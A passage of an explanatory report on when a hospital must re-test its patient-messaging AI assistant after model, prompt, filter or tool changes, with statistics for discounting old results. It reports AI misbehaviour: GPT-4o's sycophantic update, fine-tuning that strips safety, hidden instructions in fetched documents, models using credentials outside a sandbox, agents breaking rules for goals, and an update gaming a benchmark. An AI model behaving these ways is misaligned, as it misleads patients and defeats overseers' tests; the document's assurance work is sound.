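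Staff can give their reason for keeping a claim in one sentence, such as "the new filter acts only on outgoing attachments, which this test did not use", with a name and date. Once or twice a year, they should re-test a randomly chosen claim from those they kept. If it fails, they may be misjudging dependencies and should recheck the other claims they kept.

### Seven changes and three claims

In the table below, "compare" means running the old and new versions on the same requests. If their replies differ more than the replies from two runs of the old version, the hospital does a full re-test. "Read" means looking for a new risk assessment from the developer and any outside review.

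| Change | Dosing advice | Hidden instructions | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Re-test | Re-test | Read |
| Further training of the same model | Re-test | Re-test | Read |
| Hospital's system prompt | Re-test if the edit concerns medicines, tone or length; otherwise compare | Re-test if it concerns how to treat messages or records; otherwise compare | Keep |
| Safety filter | Re-test | Re-test, unless the filter only blocks more | Keep for the hospital's filter; read for the developer's |
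| Tools | Re-test if the tool supplies medical facts; otherwise compare | Re-test | Keep |
| Numerical precision | Compare | Compare | Keep |
| New use | Re-test on the new patients' messages | Re-test if new people can send text; otherwise keep | Keep |

A prompt edit about length reopens the dosing claim because a shorter reply can leave out a warning, and a length instruction lowered one of Claude Code's scores in April 2026. A stricter filter also reopens the claim, because the pharmacists count a bare refusal to someone describing an overdose as a dangerous reply.

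A new tool can cause problems even when it should make answers more accurate. Reynolds cites legal-research companies that advertised their products as free of invented answers because the software looked up real documents. A later evaluation found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. An attacker can also hide commands to the model in the documents a tool fetches.

A new use can reopen a claim even if the software has not changed. If the hospital opened the assistant to its children's clinic, the old dosing result would still be based mostly on adults' messages.

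Suppose the hospital lets the assistant read letters from outside doctors and adds a line to the prompt telling it to use them. This change reopens the hidden-instructions claim, because outsiders can now get text to the assistant by sending a letter. It also reopens the dosing claim, because the letters contain doses, some of them out of date. Staff can keep the catastrophic-risk claim, because the developer's model and safeguards have not changed.

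### Evidence that modest changes matter

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes may have caused the problem. The new signal had also weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

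OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

A hospital whose software called a dated snapshot would presumably not have received the update. But the hospital's procedure could have missed the same problem, because staff can only reopen claims that are in the register. For example, a patient who writes "it's fine to double my dose, isn't it?" needs an assistant that will disagree, and the register may not include a claim that it will. After any change to how a developer trains a model, staff should also ask what new kinds of failure the change might cause, and read a sample of replies without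 a scoring sheet.

Fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) can weaken a model's safety even when the examples are harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary instruction data weakened safety somewhat. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies with the same finding and notes that harmless examples are harder to guard against because filters for toxic text let them through.

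The problem persists in recent experiments. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful requests in a test complied with more than 52% after training on 100 harmless examples. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the models' safety training reduced the figure for one model from 83% to 54.2%, but did not preserve the original behaviour. The training adjusted every weight in the models. A developer that updates a commercial model would normally include safety training and test the result, so the increase in compliance should usually be much smaller, but a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own past replies might skip both steps.

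Switching to another model from the same company can matter just as much. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tested scientific hypotheses and was meant to keep its false-positive rate at or below 10%. When its builders replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, its estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%.

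### A gate before each update

Deployers can make re-testing a condition of adopting an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part process for this. A production contract sets measurable limits for what the application needs from the model. A set of tests, grouped by type of risk, checks each requirement separately. A compatibility gate then blocks the update and starts a review if any group misses its limit. For a programming assistant, the paper suggests requiring more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the right format, and no security violations.

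Separate limits matter because an average can improve while the most important results get worse. Suppose a new model raises the share of good replies from 90% to 95% on 900 routine messages but lowers it from 98% to 88% on 100 messages about medicines. The overall score rises from 90.8% to 94.3%, and a hospital that looked only at that score would adopt the update.

Chishti and colleagues tested the idea with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that other software might not expect. Some models returned empty output for security reasons where Haiku 3.5 had filled it in, which could be a fault or an improvement depending on the application.

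The researchers also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that a silent update might explain it. Ordinary randomness is at least as plausible. If a prompt produces passing code 80% of the time, a pass followed by a failure happens 16% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The researchers used Anthropic's website, where they could not pin a version. They also acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. The trial shows that grouped tests can reveal differences between models, but it is far too small to show how often a gate would stop a harmful update.

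A small test also cannot show that a model meets a limit of 0% or 100%. A model that passes all 25 prompts in a test could still have a failure rate as high as 11%. The hospital could instead set its gate at the pass marks it already has, such as no more than one dangerous reply in 473. The gate works only while the hospital can refuse the update by calling a snapshot that the developer has not yet retired.

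### Changes that need no new test

Sun and colleagues go further and identify changes that need no testing. Their scheme covers AI agents that analyse data and make yes-or-no findings, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same exposure as the original. It limits false positives and sorts changes by the evidence each requires.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect any finding | Report layout | Proof that the code behind the findings is identical |
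| Leaves the permitted analyses unchanged | New model, prompt edit, provider update | None beyond an earlier test of all the permitted analyses together |
| Only turns positive findings into referrals to a person | Stricter referral rule | None |
| Makes a positive finding only where a standard analysis would | Extra check that can only veto | Proof from the design |
| Chooses among tested analyses using unrelated information | Choice set by the study's declared design | A test of every analysis in the set |
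| Anything else | New rule for excluding data | A test on newly simulated data |

The second row is consistent with the 78% false-positive rate, even though it lets a developer replace the whole model without a new test. It applies only if software restricts the model to a fixed list of analyses and prevents it from calculating any number that enters a finding. The earlier test counts a false positive whenever any permitted analysis would produce one, so a worse model cannot exceed that test's rate even if it chooses analyses badly.

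The guarantee applies only to the simulated situations in the test. It assumes that real data resemble them and that the agent cannot tell the two apart. In the two trials, agents that adopted every update without checks reached false-positive rates of 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With the scheme, neither rate exceeded 4.5%.

The hospital's assistant writes its own sentences, so the dosing test must be rerun for each new model. Even if the assistant could send only replies from an approved list, a worst-case test would fail unless every reply was safe for everyone who might receive it. "Take your methotrexate once a week" is right for one patient but could be dangerous for another. The referral rule is easier to apply here. Sending more dosing questions to a nurse cannot make the assistant itself give more bad advice, but a slow answer could harm someone with an emergency, so the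 claim about delays would stay open.

Sun and colleagues also address the risk that, over many updates, a bad one passes by luck. The hospital's dosing test gives an assistant at exactly the 1% limit a 5% chance of passing. If 14 successive updates were all at that limit, at least one would probably pass. Sun and colleagues propose dividing a fixed lifetime risk of such passes among all future updates, with smaller shares for later ones. With a total risk of 5%, the hospital would need 348 clean replies for the first update, 486 for the second and 806 for the tenth, compared with 299 for a single test.

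### What the law treats as a significant change

| Rule | What makes a change significant | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A significant change in how the developer deploys the model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk | A public report no later than release |
| California's SB 53 | The developer sets and publishes its own test | A public report no later than release |
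| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or that alters the system's purpose | A new assessment |
| EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models | As a guide, using more than a third of the original model's training compute | Whoever modified the model takes on a provider's duties for the modification |
| US change control plans for medical devices | A change outside the approved plan | Usually a new application |

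The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives three examples of a "substantial modification": allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. It is also unclear whether the definition covers new training, because it concerns how the developer deploys the model, but elsewhere the bill treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of substantial modification. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

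Both American texts are about catastrophic risk, so a change that affected only dosing advice would not count under either. The EU's compute guideline is instead used to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. A modification below its threshold of a third of the model's original compute can still be dangerous. Training on 100 examples uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model relies on the developer's test scores and knowledge. It can work only for properties that the developer measures, so it could miss a problem like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which had good scores before release.

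The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans let a manufacturer get approval for a range of changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early version that combined monitoring in real use with a two-part plan: a list of the changes the manufacturer expects to make and a protocol for making them safely. In its final guidance of December 2024, the agency also asks manufacturers to assess the planned changes' benefits and risks. A manufacturer that stays within an approved plan does not need a new application for each change.

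The hospital could write a similar plan for its own edits. It might approve changes to opening hours and phone numbers in advance, as long as a comparison of the old and new versions shows nothing unexpected. Such a plan would work less well for a developer's next model, because developers discover much of what a new model can do only after training it.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) suggests a way to check whether an update affected only what it was meant to. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect. The developer then runs the old and new versions side by side on real traffic and counts every changed decision on other inputs as leakage, allowing for how often a model's decisions vary on the same input. Improvements also count as leakage. If an edit about appointments made dosing replies safer, the hospital would still want to know, because it had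 not expected the edit to affect dosing.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall complain that laws use terms such as "material change" without defining how much a model's behaviour has to change to qualify. They propose three triggers with different consequences.

- **Capability.** The model's score on a set of benchmarks shifts by more than a set amount, its refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The developer must evaluate it again in full.
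- **Drift.** Replies to a large set of fixed prompts move further than a set threshold. The developer must update its documentation.
- **Component.** The developer changes a part around the model, such as a system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule. It must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would help the hospital most, because the hospital's procedure starts with finding out what changed. It also covers the parts that existing rules mostly neglect. The other two triggers depend on what the tests include. The GPT-4o update would plausibly have set off the drift trigger, which requires only new documentation, but a capability test built around refusals might have missed the update.

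Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that developers could tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour changed in ways those tests don't measure.

### Who decides what is minor

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill, developers make the first decision about whether a change is substantial. They have to publish how they decide, and the bill would add government criteria, but developers would still apply them. They have a reason to call a change minor, since that avoids a report and possibly a delay. They can also misjudge a change in good faith. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

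There are good reasons to let developers decide first. They know what they changed, and waiting for an outsider's approval could delay an urgent security fix. The bill would also impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a developer failed to publish a required report. But the penalty works only if somebody discovers the change and shows that it was substantial.

A better arrangement would let the developer propose a label but require it to log every change, even minor ones, so that outsiders could re-test a random sample. If a developer mislabelled five changes as minor in a year and an assessor checked one minor change in ten, the assessor would have about a 41% chance of examining at least one of the mislabelled changes. Checking one in five would raise this to 67%, though even this would be more lenient than carmakers' rules for their suppliers.

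Until developers keep such logs, the hospital should use a developer's "major" or "minor" label only to increase testing. Staff re-test after any update labeled major. When an update is labeled minor, they still look up which claims depend on the changed part and compare the old and new versions themselves.

The hospital has the same conflict of interest over its own edits, so someone outside the project, such as a member of the patient-safety committee, should confirm each label and sign the reasons for keeping each claim.

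## How much earlier results count after a change

When a change reopens a claim, the hospital group could discard the old test result and start again, or keep it and give it less weight. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too strict, because a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does. The old evidence is therefore only a little less relevant after such a change, though it is difficult to decide how much less weight to give it.

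### Results, developers and tests age differently

A test result on one version loses value suddenly when something changes, rather than gradually over time. If the hospital's snapshot, prompt, filter and mix of patients had stayed the same, last year's dosing result would be as good as last week's. A result's age matters mainly because the hospital can't be sure that nothing has changed since the test.

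Confidence in a developer's testing should fade more slowly, since a company may keep the same staff and methods through several models. Suppose the hospital counts each release 0.9 times as much as the one after it. Ten clean releases then count as about 6.5, and the chance that the next claim holds, starting from a uniform prior, is 88% instead of the 92% they would give at full weight. Under this rule the weighted total never exceeds ten, so no developer's estimate can rise above 92%, however long its record. That seems about right for companies whose test teams and methods turn over within a few years.

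A test can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because attackers improve. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4–7.9% of the attacks that drew harmful content from one generation also worked on another. Old attacks worked on Gemma 4 only 1.4–2.8% of the time, while attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time. A tester who only replayed the old attacks would have thought the model several times safer than it was. The hospital should keep its old hidden-instruction attacks to check that known vulnerabilities stay fixed, but passing those tests is only weak evidence that a new model is safe.

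### The discount factor

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they use an earlier trial to help analyse a new one. A common solution is the power prior, which Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, in *The Power Prior*, review in detail. Let θ be the true failure rate and D₀ the old data. The likelihood, L(θ | D₀), is the probability of getting the old data if the rate were θ. The analyst raises it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, the discount factor:

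π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

π₀(θ) is what the analyst believed before seeing any data, and the left-hand side is the starting point for the new test. The old data count in full when a₀ is 1 and not at all when a₀ is 0.

For a test with no failures, the likelihood of *n* safe replies is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Raising it to the power a₀ gives (1 − θ)^(a₀n), the likelihood of a₀n safe replies. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* gives the same interpretation for patients, where an old study of n₀ people counts as a study of a₀n₀ people. If the old test had some failures, a₀ shrinks the numbers of failures and successes in the same proportion, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows for yes-or-no outcomes.

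The table starts from 2,995 clean replies, enough for an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

| Discount factor | Clean replies the old test is worth | Upper bound | New clean replies needed to get back to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,498 | 0.2% | 1,498 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1% | 2,696 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 9.5% | 2,966 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 2,995 |

The saving can be larger when the old test included a failure, because the failure is discounted too. Suppose the hospital's assistant passed with one dangerous reply in 473, which supports a bound of 1%. At a factor of 0.5, the same result supports a bound of only 1.6%. With a uniform prior, about 152 new clean replies would bring the bound back to 1%, a third of the work of a complete re-test.

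Giving earlier results too much weight can make the new test pointless. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a drug that has already succeeded in adults and is then tested in children. If the adult results counted in full, they would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. A hospital would have much the same problem if it counted 2,995 clean replies from an earlier model in full alongside a 59-request test of a new one.

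The main criticism of the power prior is that nobody knows what the factor should be. Ibrahim and colleagues strongly recommend repeating the analysis with other values, including 0 and 1. If the assistant passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.2, the decision depends on a guess, and the hospital should run the full test. Staff should also write the factor down before they see any new results. Otherwise, a team that wants the update can try different factors until the assistant passes.

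### Small updates add up

The factors for successive updates multiply. If each small update leaves an earlier result with 0.9 of its weight, ten updates leave it with 0.35 and 22 leave it with about 0.1. With one such update a week, 2,995 clean replies would count as only 295 after five months, even if no single update looked important.

The hospital can replace the lost weight by grading new replies after each update. Ibrahim and colleagues allow a separate factor for each old dataset, so recent tests can count more than older ones. If staff grade *n* new replies after every update and all are safe, the total weight settles at n/(1 − a₀). Holding the bound at 1% requires a total weight of 299, or about 150 new replies per update when a₀ is 0.5 and 30 when it is 0.9.

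Thirty replies are enough only if the updates really are small. An assistant whose failure rate had jumped from 0.1% to 5% would still give 30 safe replies in a row 21% of the time, and the hospital would then go on calculating a bound of 1%.

### Updates that break a claim or leave it intact

A different model fits sudden changes better. It assumes that an update either leaves the claim intact, with the old failure rate r₀, or breaks it, with a higher rate r₁. If *b* is the chance of breakage before testing, then after *n* clean replies it becomes

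P(broken) = b(1 − r₁)ⁿ / [b(1 − r₁)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − r₀)ⁿ]

Suppose *b* is 5% and an intact assistant fails 0.1% of the time. The hospital sends 59 new requests.

| Dangerous replies out of 59 | Chance of breakage, if a broken assistant fails 5% of the time | Chance of breakage, if it fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 51% |

A short test is very good at ruling out a large breakage but nearly useless against a subtle one. If the suspected breakage would make 0.5% of replies fail, reducing the suspicion to 0.3% would take more than 700 clean replies. The hospital therefore has to decide how small a breakage it needs to catch. For the dosing claim, the natural choice is the 1% limit. At that failure rate, 59 clean replies reduce the suspicion only from 5% to 3%, and 299 reduce it to about 0.35%.

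The two models differ most when the new results are bad. Suppose the hospital had 2,995 safe replies from the old version and discounted them to a tenth. It then got two dangerous replies out of 59 from the new version. The new test alone gives a failure rate of 3.4%. Adding the discounted record lowers the average estimate to 0.8%, because the record still counts as 300 safe replies. The break-or-intact model gives 4.4% if we assume that a broken assistant fails 5% of the time. The two failures make it likely that the update broke the assistant, so this model gives the old record almost no weight.

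The FDA calls this kind of clash prior-data conflict. In its draft, it describes "dynamic" methods that borrow less from old data when the new data look different, and warns that they need more settings, such as how to measure the difference. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the robust mixture prior, a method close to the break-or-intact model. The method averages a prior drawn from the old data with a vague one, weighting the vague prior by the probability of conflict.

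However, the vague part can be too easy to dismiss. If it is a uniform prior, most of the breakages it covers are enormous. With a 5% weight on conflict and 2,995 clean old replies, 59 clean new ones would cut that weight to about 0.1%. The hospital would then be more confident than the 0.5% column of the table justifies, so it is better for the hospital to specify the size of breakage it is worried about.

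The fine-tuning experiments described earlier give good reason to expect sudden breakages in AI models. After training on 100 harmless examples, models went from complying with none of the harmful requests to complying with more than half. Any discount factor above zero would still give the earlier results some weight, so it would describe such a change poorly.

### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

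Developers usually say that a new model is safer than the old one, and often they are right. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far such a belief can support a claim about the new system's reliability. The assessor only has to state how confident they are that the old system's failure rate is below a given limit, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse. The method finds the highest average failure rate for the new system that is consistent with both judgements.

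In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and 90% sure that the replacement is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case average failure rate for the replacement is 11%. It is this high because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a replacement that fails every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%.

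This is the break-or-intact calculation, with the breakage chosen to be as damaging as possible for the number of tests. After ten clean tests, the worst case is a broken system that fails about 10% of the time. There is still about a 4% chance that the system is broken in this way, which can't be seen from the reassuring average failure rate of 0.5%. A hospital should look at both numbers before it lets the assistant answer patients.

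The worst-case average in this example can never fall below 0.1%, even after a million clean tests. The assessor has said only that the new system is no worse than the old one and that the old one is probably no worse than 0.1%, so neither has to be better than 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old software is free of faults, but nobody could credibly claim that about a large language model.

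Their most useful warning is against using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is cautious only until the first clean test. After that, the estimated failure rate falls faster than the assessor's beliefs justify, because clean tests show that the new system isn't terrible but not that it is better than a good old one. In another of their examples, the failure rate estimated this way after 100,000 clean tests is only about a third of the worst case.

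Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) found in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, under some reasonable-looking assumptions, more good experience with the old system eventually lowers confidence in the new one. The assessor may know only that systems built by the new method are usually no worse than those built by the old method. An exceptionally safe old system is hard to match, so its replacement may be one of the exceptions.

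The effect disappears if the new version is probably no worse *however good the old one was*, as when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing vehicle. Even then, the old record has a ceiling. With unlimited clean experience of the old version, the assessor's guaranteed confidence in the new one is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where φ is the confidence that the change did no harm, ε is the low failure rate the engineers aimed for, *p* is the highest acceptable rate and *n* is the number of clean tests of the new version. This has the same form as the break-or-intact formula. Before any new tests it equals φ. If the hospital is 90% sure that an update did no harm, a million good replies from the old version cannot make it more than 90% sure about the new one.

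Adding a filter that sends more questions to a nurse is fairly similar to the safety-monitor case, but replacing the base model is not. The new model is a separate product of a similar process, so even excellent results from its predecessor are rather weak evidence about it.

### Testing both versions on the same requests

While the old snapshot is still available, the hospital can send the same requests to both versions. The two will get the same grade on most requests, and those requests don't help show which version is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the requests on which the grades differ. If neither version were better, each of these requests would be equally likely to favor either one.

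Suppose the old version fails 10 of the hospital's 200 hardest requests and the new one fails 17. If each version got different requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. But suppose both got the same requests and failed nine of them in common, while eight others were failed only by the new version and one only by the old. If the update made no difference, the new version would account for eight or more of the nine requests that only one version failed just 2% of the time, so this result is much better evidence that the update did harm.

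The test depends on disagreements, and the smallest result that reaches the usual 5% standard is five regressions and no improvements. At failure rates well under 1%, the 473 ordinary requests may not produce five, so the deliberately hard requests are more useful here.

The hospital could save money by keeping the old version's grades and running only the new version. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines when this is safe. With a budget of 256 new replies, the hospital can make 256 comparisons if it reuses the saved grades, but only 128 if it tests both versions again. The obvious danger is the winner's curse. If a team tries four models on one set of questions and picks the highest scorer, that model was probably partly lucky on those questions.

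Chen and Li prove that this luck works in the tester's favour when deciding whether to upgrade. The new version has to beat the old version's inflated score, so the chance of approving an upgrade that is no improvement stays within its limit. A hospital looking for harm would get some false alarms instead of missed regressions, which is the better mistake. In 224 groups of trials on two small open-weight models, their method reliably blocked harmful updates. However, their prospective trials did not show better decisions than fresh testing at the same cost, so the benefit is mainly that the method needs fewer queries.

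The proof requires the developer to decide how it will make the update before anyone sees the results on the shared questions. If the developer has seen the questions, the new version's score may be the inflated one. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of an update that copies the right answer to every stored test and gets everything else wrong. It would pass a fixed benchmark despite a true error rate of 100%. Saved grades therefore suit private questions that the hospital has sent to the developer's servers only once or twice.

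Comparing every version with one fixed reference keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed over many updates, but only until the developer retires the reference. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a "bridge" test between the old reference and its replacement, and a running limit on the total decline. Without the running limit, if each bridge test allows a loss of 0.2 percentage points, a loss of one point could go unnoticed over five replacements, and that is the most the hospital accepts. Lonkar's framework is mathematical, and nobody has tried it on a working agent. The hospital can still use the bridge test if it runs it during the overlap period, before the old snapshot disappears.

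### What version histories suggest

The discount factor a₀ is better based on records of how much safety results have changed between versions than on intuition. If n trials produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(a₀n), so a factor of 0.5 doubles the bound and 0.1 multiplies it by ten. To cover an update that makes failures *k* times as common, the factor must be at most 1/*k*.

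One of the largest recent changes was an improvement in Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing agents. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The table also shows Anthropic's figures for harmful requests and the Gemma results.

| Test | Older version | Newer version | Highest factor that would have covered the change |
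|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox, Mythos 5 to 5.2 | 39% | 3.1% | 1 |
| Harmful requests over the API, Fable 5 to 5.1 | 3.06% | 5.33% | 0.57 |
| Harmful requests on claude.ai, Fable 5 to 5.1 | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.98 |
| Successful attacks, Gemma 2 to 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% | 0.56 |
| Successful attacks, Gemma 3 to 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% | 1 |

A factor of 0.5 would have covered all five comparisons, but this is weak support for using it because the comparisons are few and not a random sample. The Gemma figures come from only three runs per model, and the Gemma 2 result varied widely between runs. In the sandbox comparison, one update cut the rate to about a thirteenth of its earlier value. A developer working to fix a problem is more likely to produce a large fall than an equally large rise, but an update that undid this improvement would need a factor of 0.08.

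Averages can also hide changes in both directions. Cybercrime dominated the successful attacks on the first three Gemma generations but almost vanished from those on Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still worked 52.8% of the time. A hospital with separate claims about separate harms should give each claim its own factor.

To use the break-or-intact model, the hospital needs to know how often updates make things clearly worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent may break rules to reach its goal. The rate of misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT were clearly more than noise. Two out of nine is 22%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 60%. A 5% chance of breakage therefore looks low for a new generation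 of model, though it may be reasonable for a smaller update. If the hospital starts from a 20% chance instead, 59 clean replies would lower it to 1.3% if breakage means a 5% failure rate, but only to 16% if it means a 0.5% failure rate.

Other evidence suggests more stability. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusals differ less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate of unnecessary refusals on a set of prompts about demographic groups rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The study concludes that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family. However, it used single written prompts of a kind that developers have trained models to handle for years, while the clear rises in misconduct came from agents working under pressure to reach a goal.

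A low harm score can also depend on refusals that a later version no longer makes. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Claude models had the highest rates of default refusal, which helped keep their harm ratings low, and that newer GPT and Claude versions refused much less than their predecessors. If the hospital's old dosing result was good mainly because the assistant declined difficult questions, and the new version answers them, the old result is little evidence that those answers are safe. Staff should compare the two versions' refusal rates before carrying over any earlier result.

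On this evidence, the hospital should set the factor to zero for its highest-harm claims whenever the base model changes, and run all 473 requests. That agrees with IEC 61508 and costs about $5,000. A factor of around 0.5 is defensible for ordinary claims such as tone and jargon, or for a small prompt edit that leaves the replies much the same.

### Expiry dates

If a register entry is marked "passed" with no end date, people may rely on it for too long. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers find out how long a safety case is valid and why that period is justified.

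According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous ability, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below it too. But the safety case relied on Gemini lacking both stealth and awareness of its own situation. Some of the abilities underlying these also make a product more useful, so DeepMind was working to build what would eventually invalidate its own argument. For this reason, the reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

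A developer claiming that a model lacks an ability could use the pace of progress to justify how long its test results remain valid. If a model scored 40 on a test with an alert threshold of 70, and recent models had gained about 10 points a quarter, models would reach the threshold in about nine months at that rate. Progress can speed up, so it would be more prudent for the result to expire after four months, or sooner if any new model scored above 55.

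The hospital can calculate when to retest its dosing claim from the rate of undisclosed changes. If changes that break the claim occur at random, on average λ times a year, the chance that at least one has happened after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). Under the earlier assumption that λ is 0.2, the chance reaches 5% after 94 days. If the weekly checks catch three quarters of such changes, λ falls to 0.05 and the chance takes about a year to reach 5%. The cost calculation may still give an earlier date, and the hospital should use whichever date comes first.

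The hospital no longer has good evidence for an expired claim, though the claim may still be true. The register should therefore include what happens on the expiry date. For the dosing claim, the entry would change to "unproven", and a nurse would approve every reply about medicines until the assistant passed a new test.

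## Failed re-tests, manipulation and the return of trust

Suppose the hospital group's assistant fails its next dosing test, with 12 dangerous replies in 473 when the plan allowed one. The measured rate is 2.5%, or about 51 dangerous replies in a month with 2,000 risky requests. The group should have a nurse approve every reply about medicines from that day, or go back to an older snapshot that passed. It can do either before it knows the cause. Working out what the result means for the developer's claim takes longer.

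### From a failed result to a confirmed one

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells drug laboratories to look for their own mistakes first when a result falls outside specification. A supervisor goes over the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, checks the calculations and confirms that the instruments worked, if possible before anyone discards the test solutions. If they find no error, the manufacturer reviews production and may test again. The guidance isn't binding, but the regulations behind it require a written investigation of every failed result, even when the manufacturer has already rejected the batch.

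The hospital's equivalent of the test solutions is a complete record of the test. It includes the requests and replies, the model name returned with each reply, the times, the prompt and filter versions, the fictional patient records and each pharmacist's grades. Staff should save a copy that nobody can edit, then look for any errors of their own, such as a broken record lookup that gave the assistant the wrong child's weight. Another pharmacist should regrade the 12 failures mixed with perhaps 50 passes, without knowing which are which, because rechecking only the failures could lower the failure count but not raise it.

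The FDA distinguishes retesting the original sample from taking a new one. For the hospital, sending the same 473 requests again would help reveal a temporary server fault, while sending 473 new requests would be a new test of the claim. Staff should decide in advance how many times they will do each. FDA inspectors have found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". An assistant exactly at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing the hospital's test on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

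The FDA also objects to averaging a failed result with later ones. Its example is a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, although the later tests tend to confirm the first failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test may be unreliable.

Pooling the hospital's counts can mislead in the same way. Nine failures in the new sample would confirm the problem. One failure would make the pooled rate 13 in 946, or 1.4%, which describes neither test well. If the failure rate had not changed, at least 12 of the 13 failures would fall in the first test only about 0.2% of the time. Staff should then look for a change between the tests, such as a silent update.

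| Finding | What happens to the first result | Effect on the developer's track record |
|---|---|---|
| A tester's error clearly explains the failure | The new result replaces it, but staff keep the original and explain the error | None |
| The failure recurs and staff find no error of their own | It stands | A failure, if the test matched the developer's conditions |
| The failure doesn't recur and nobody finds a cause | It counts alongside the new result | Inconclusive |

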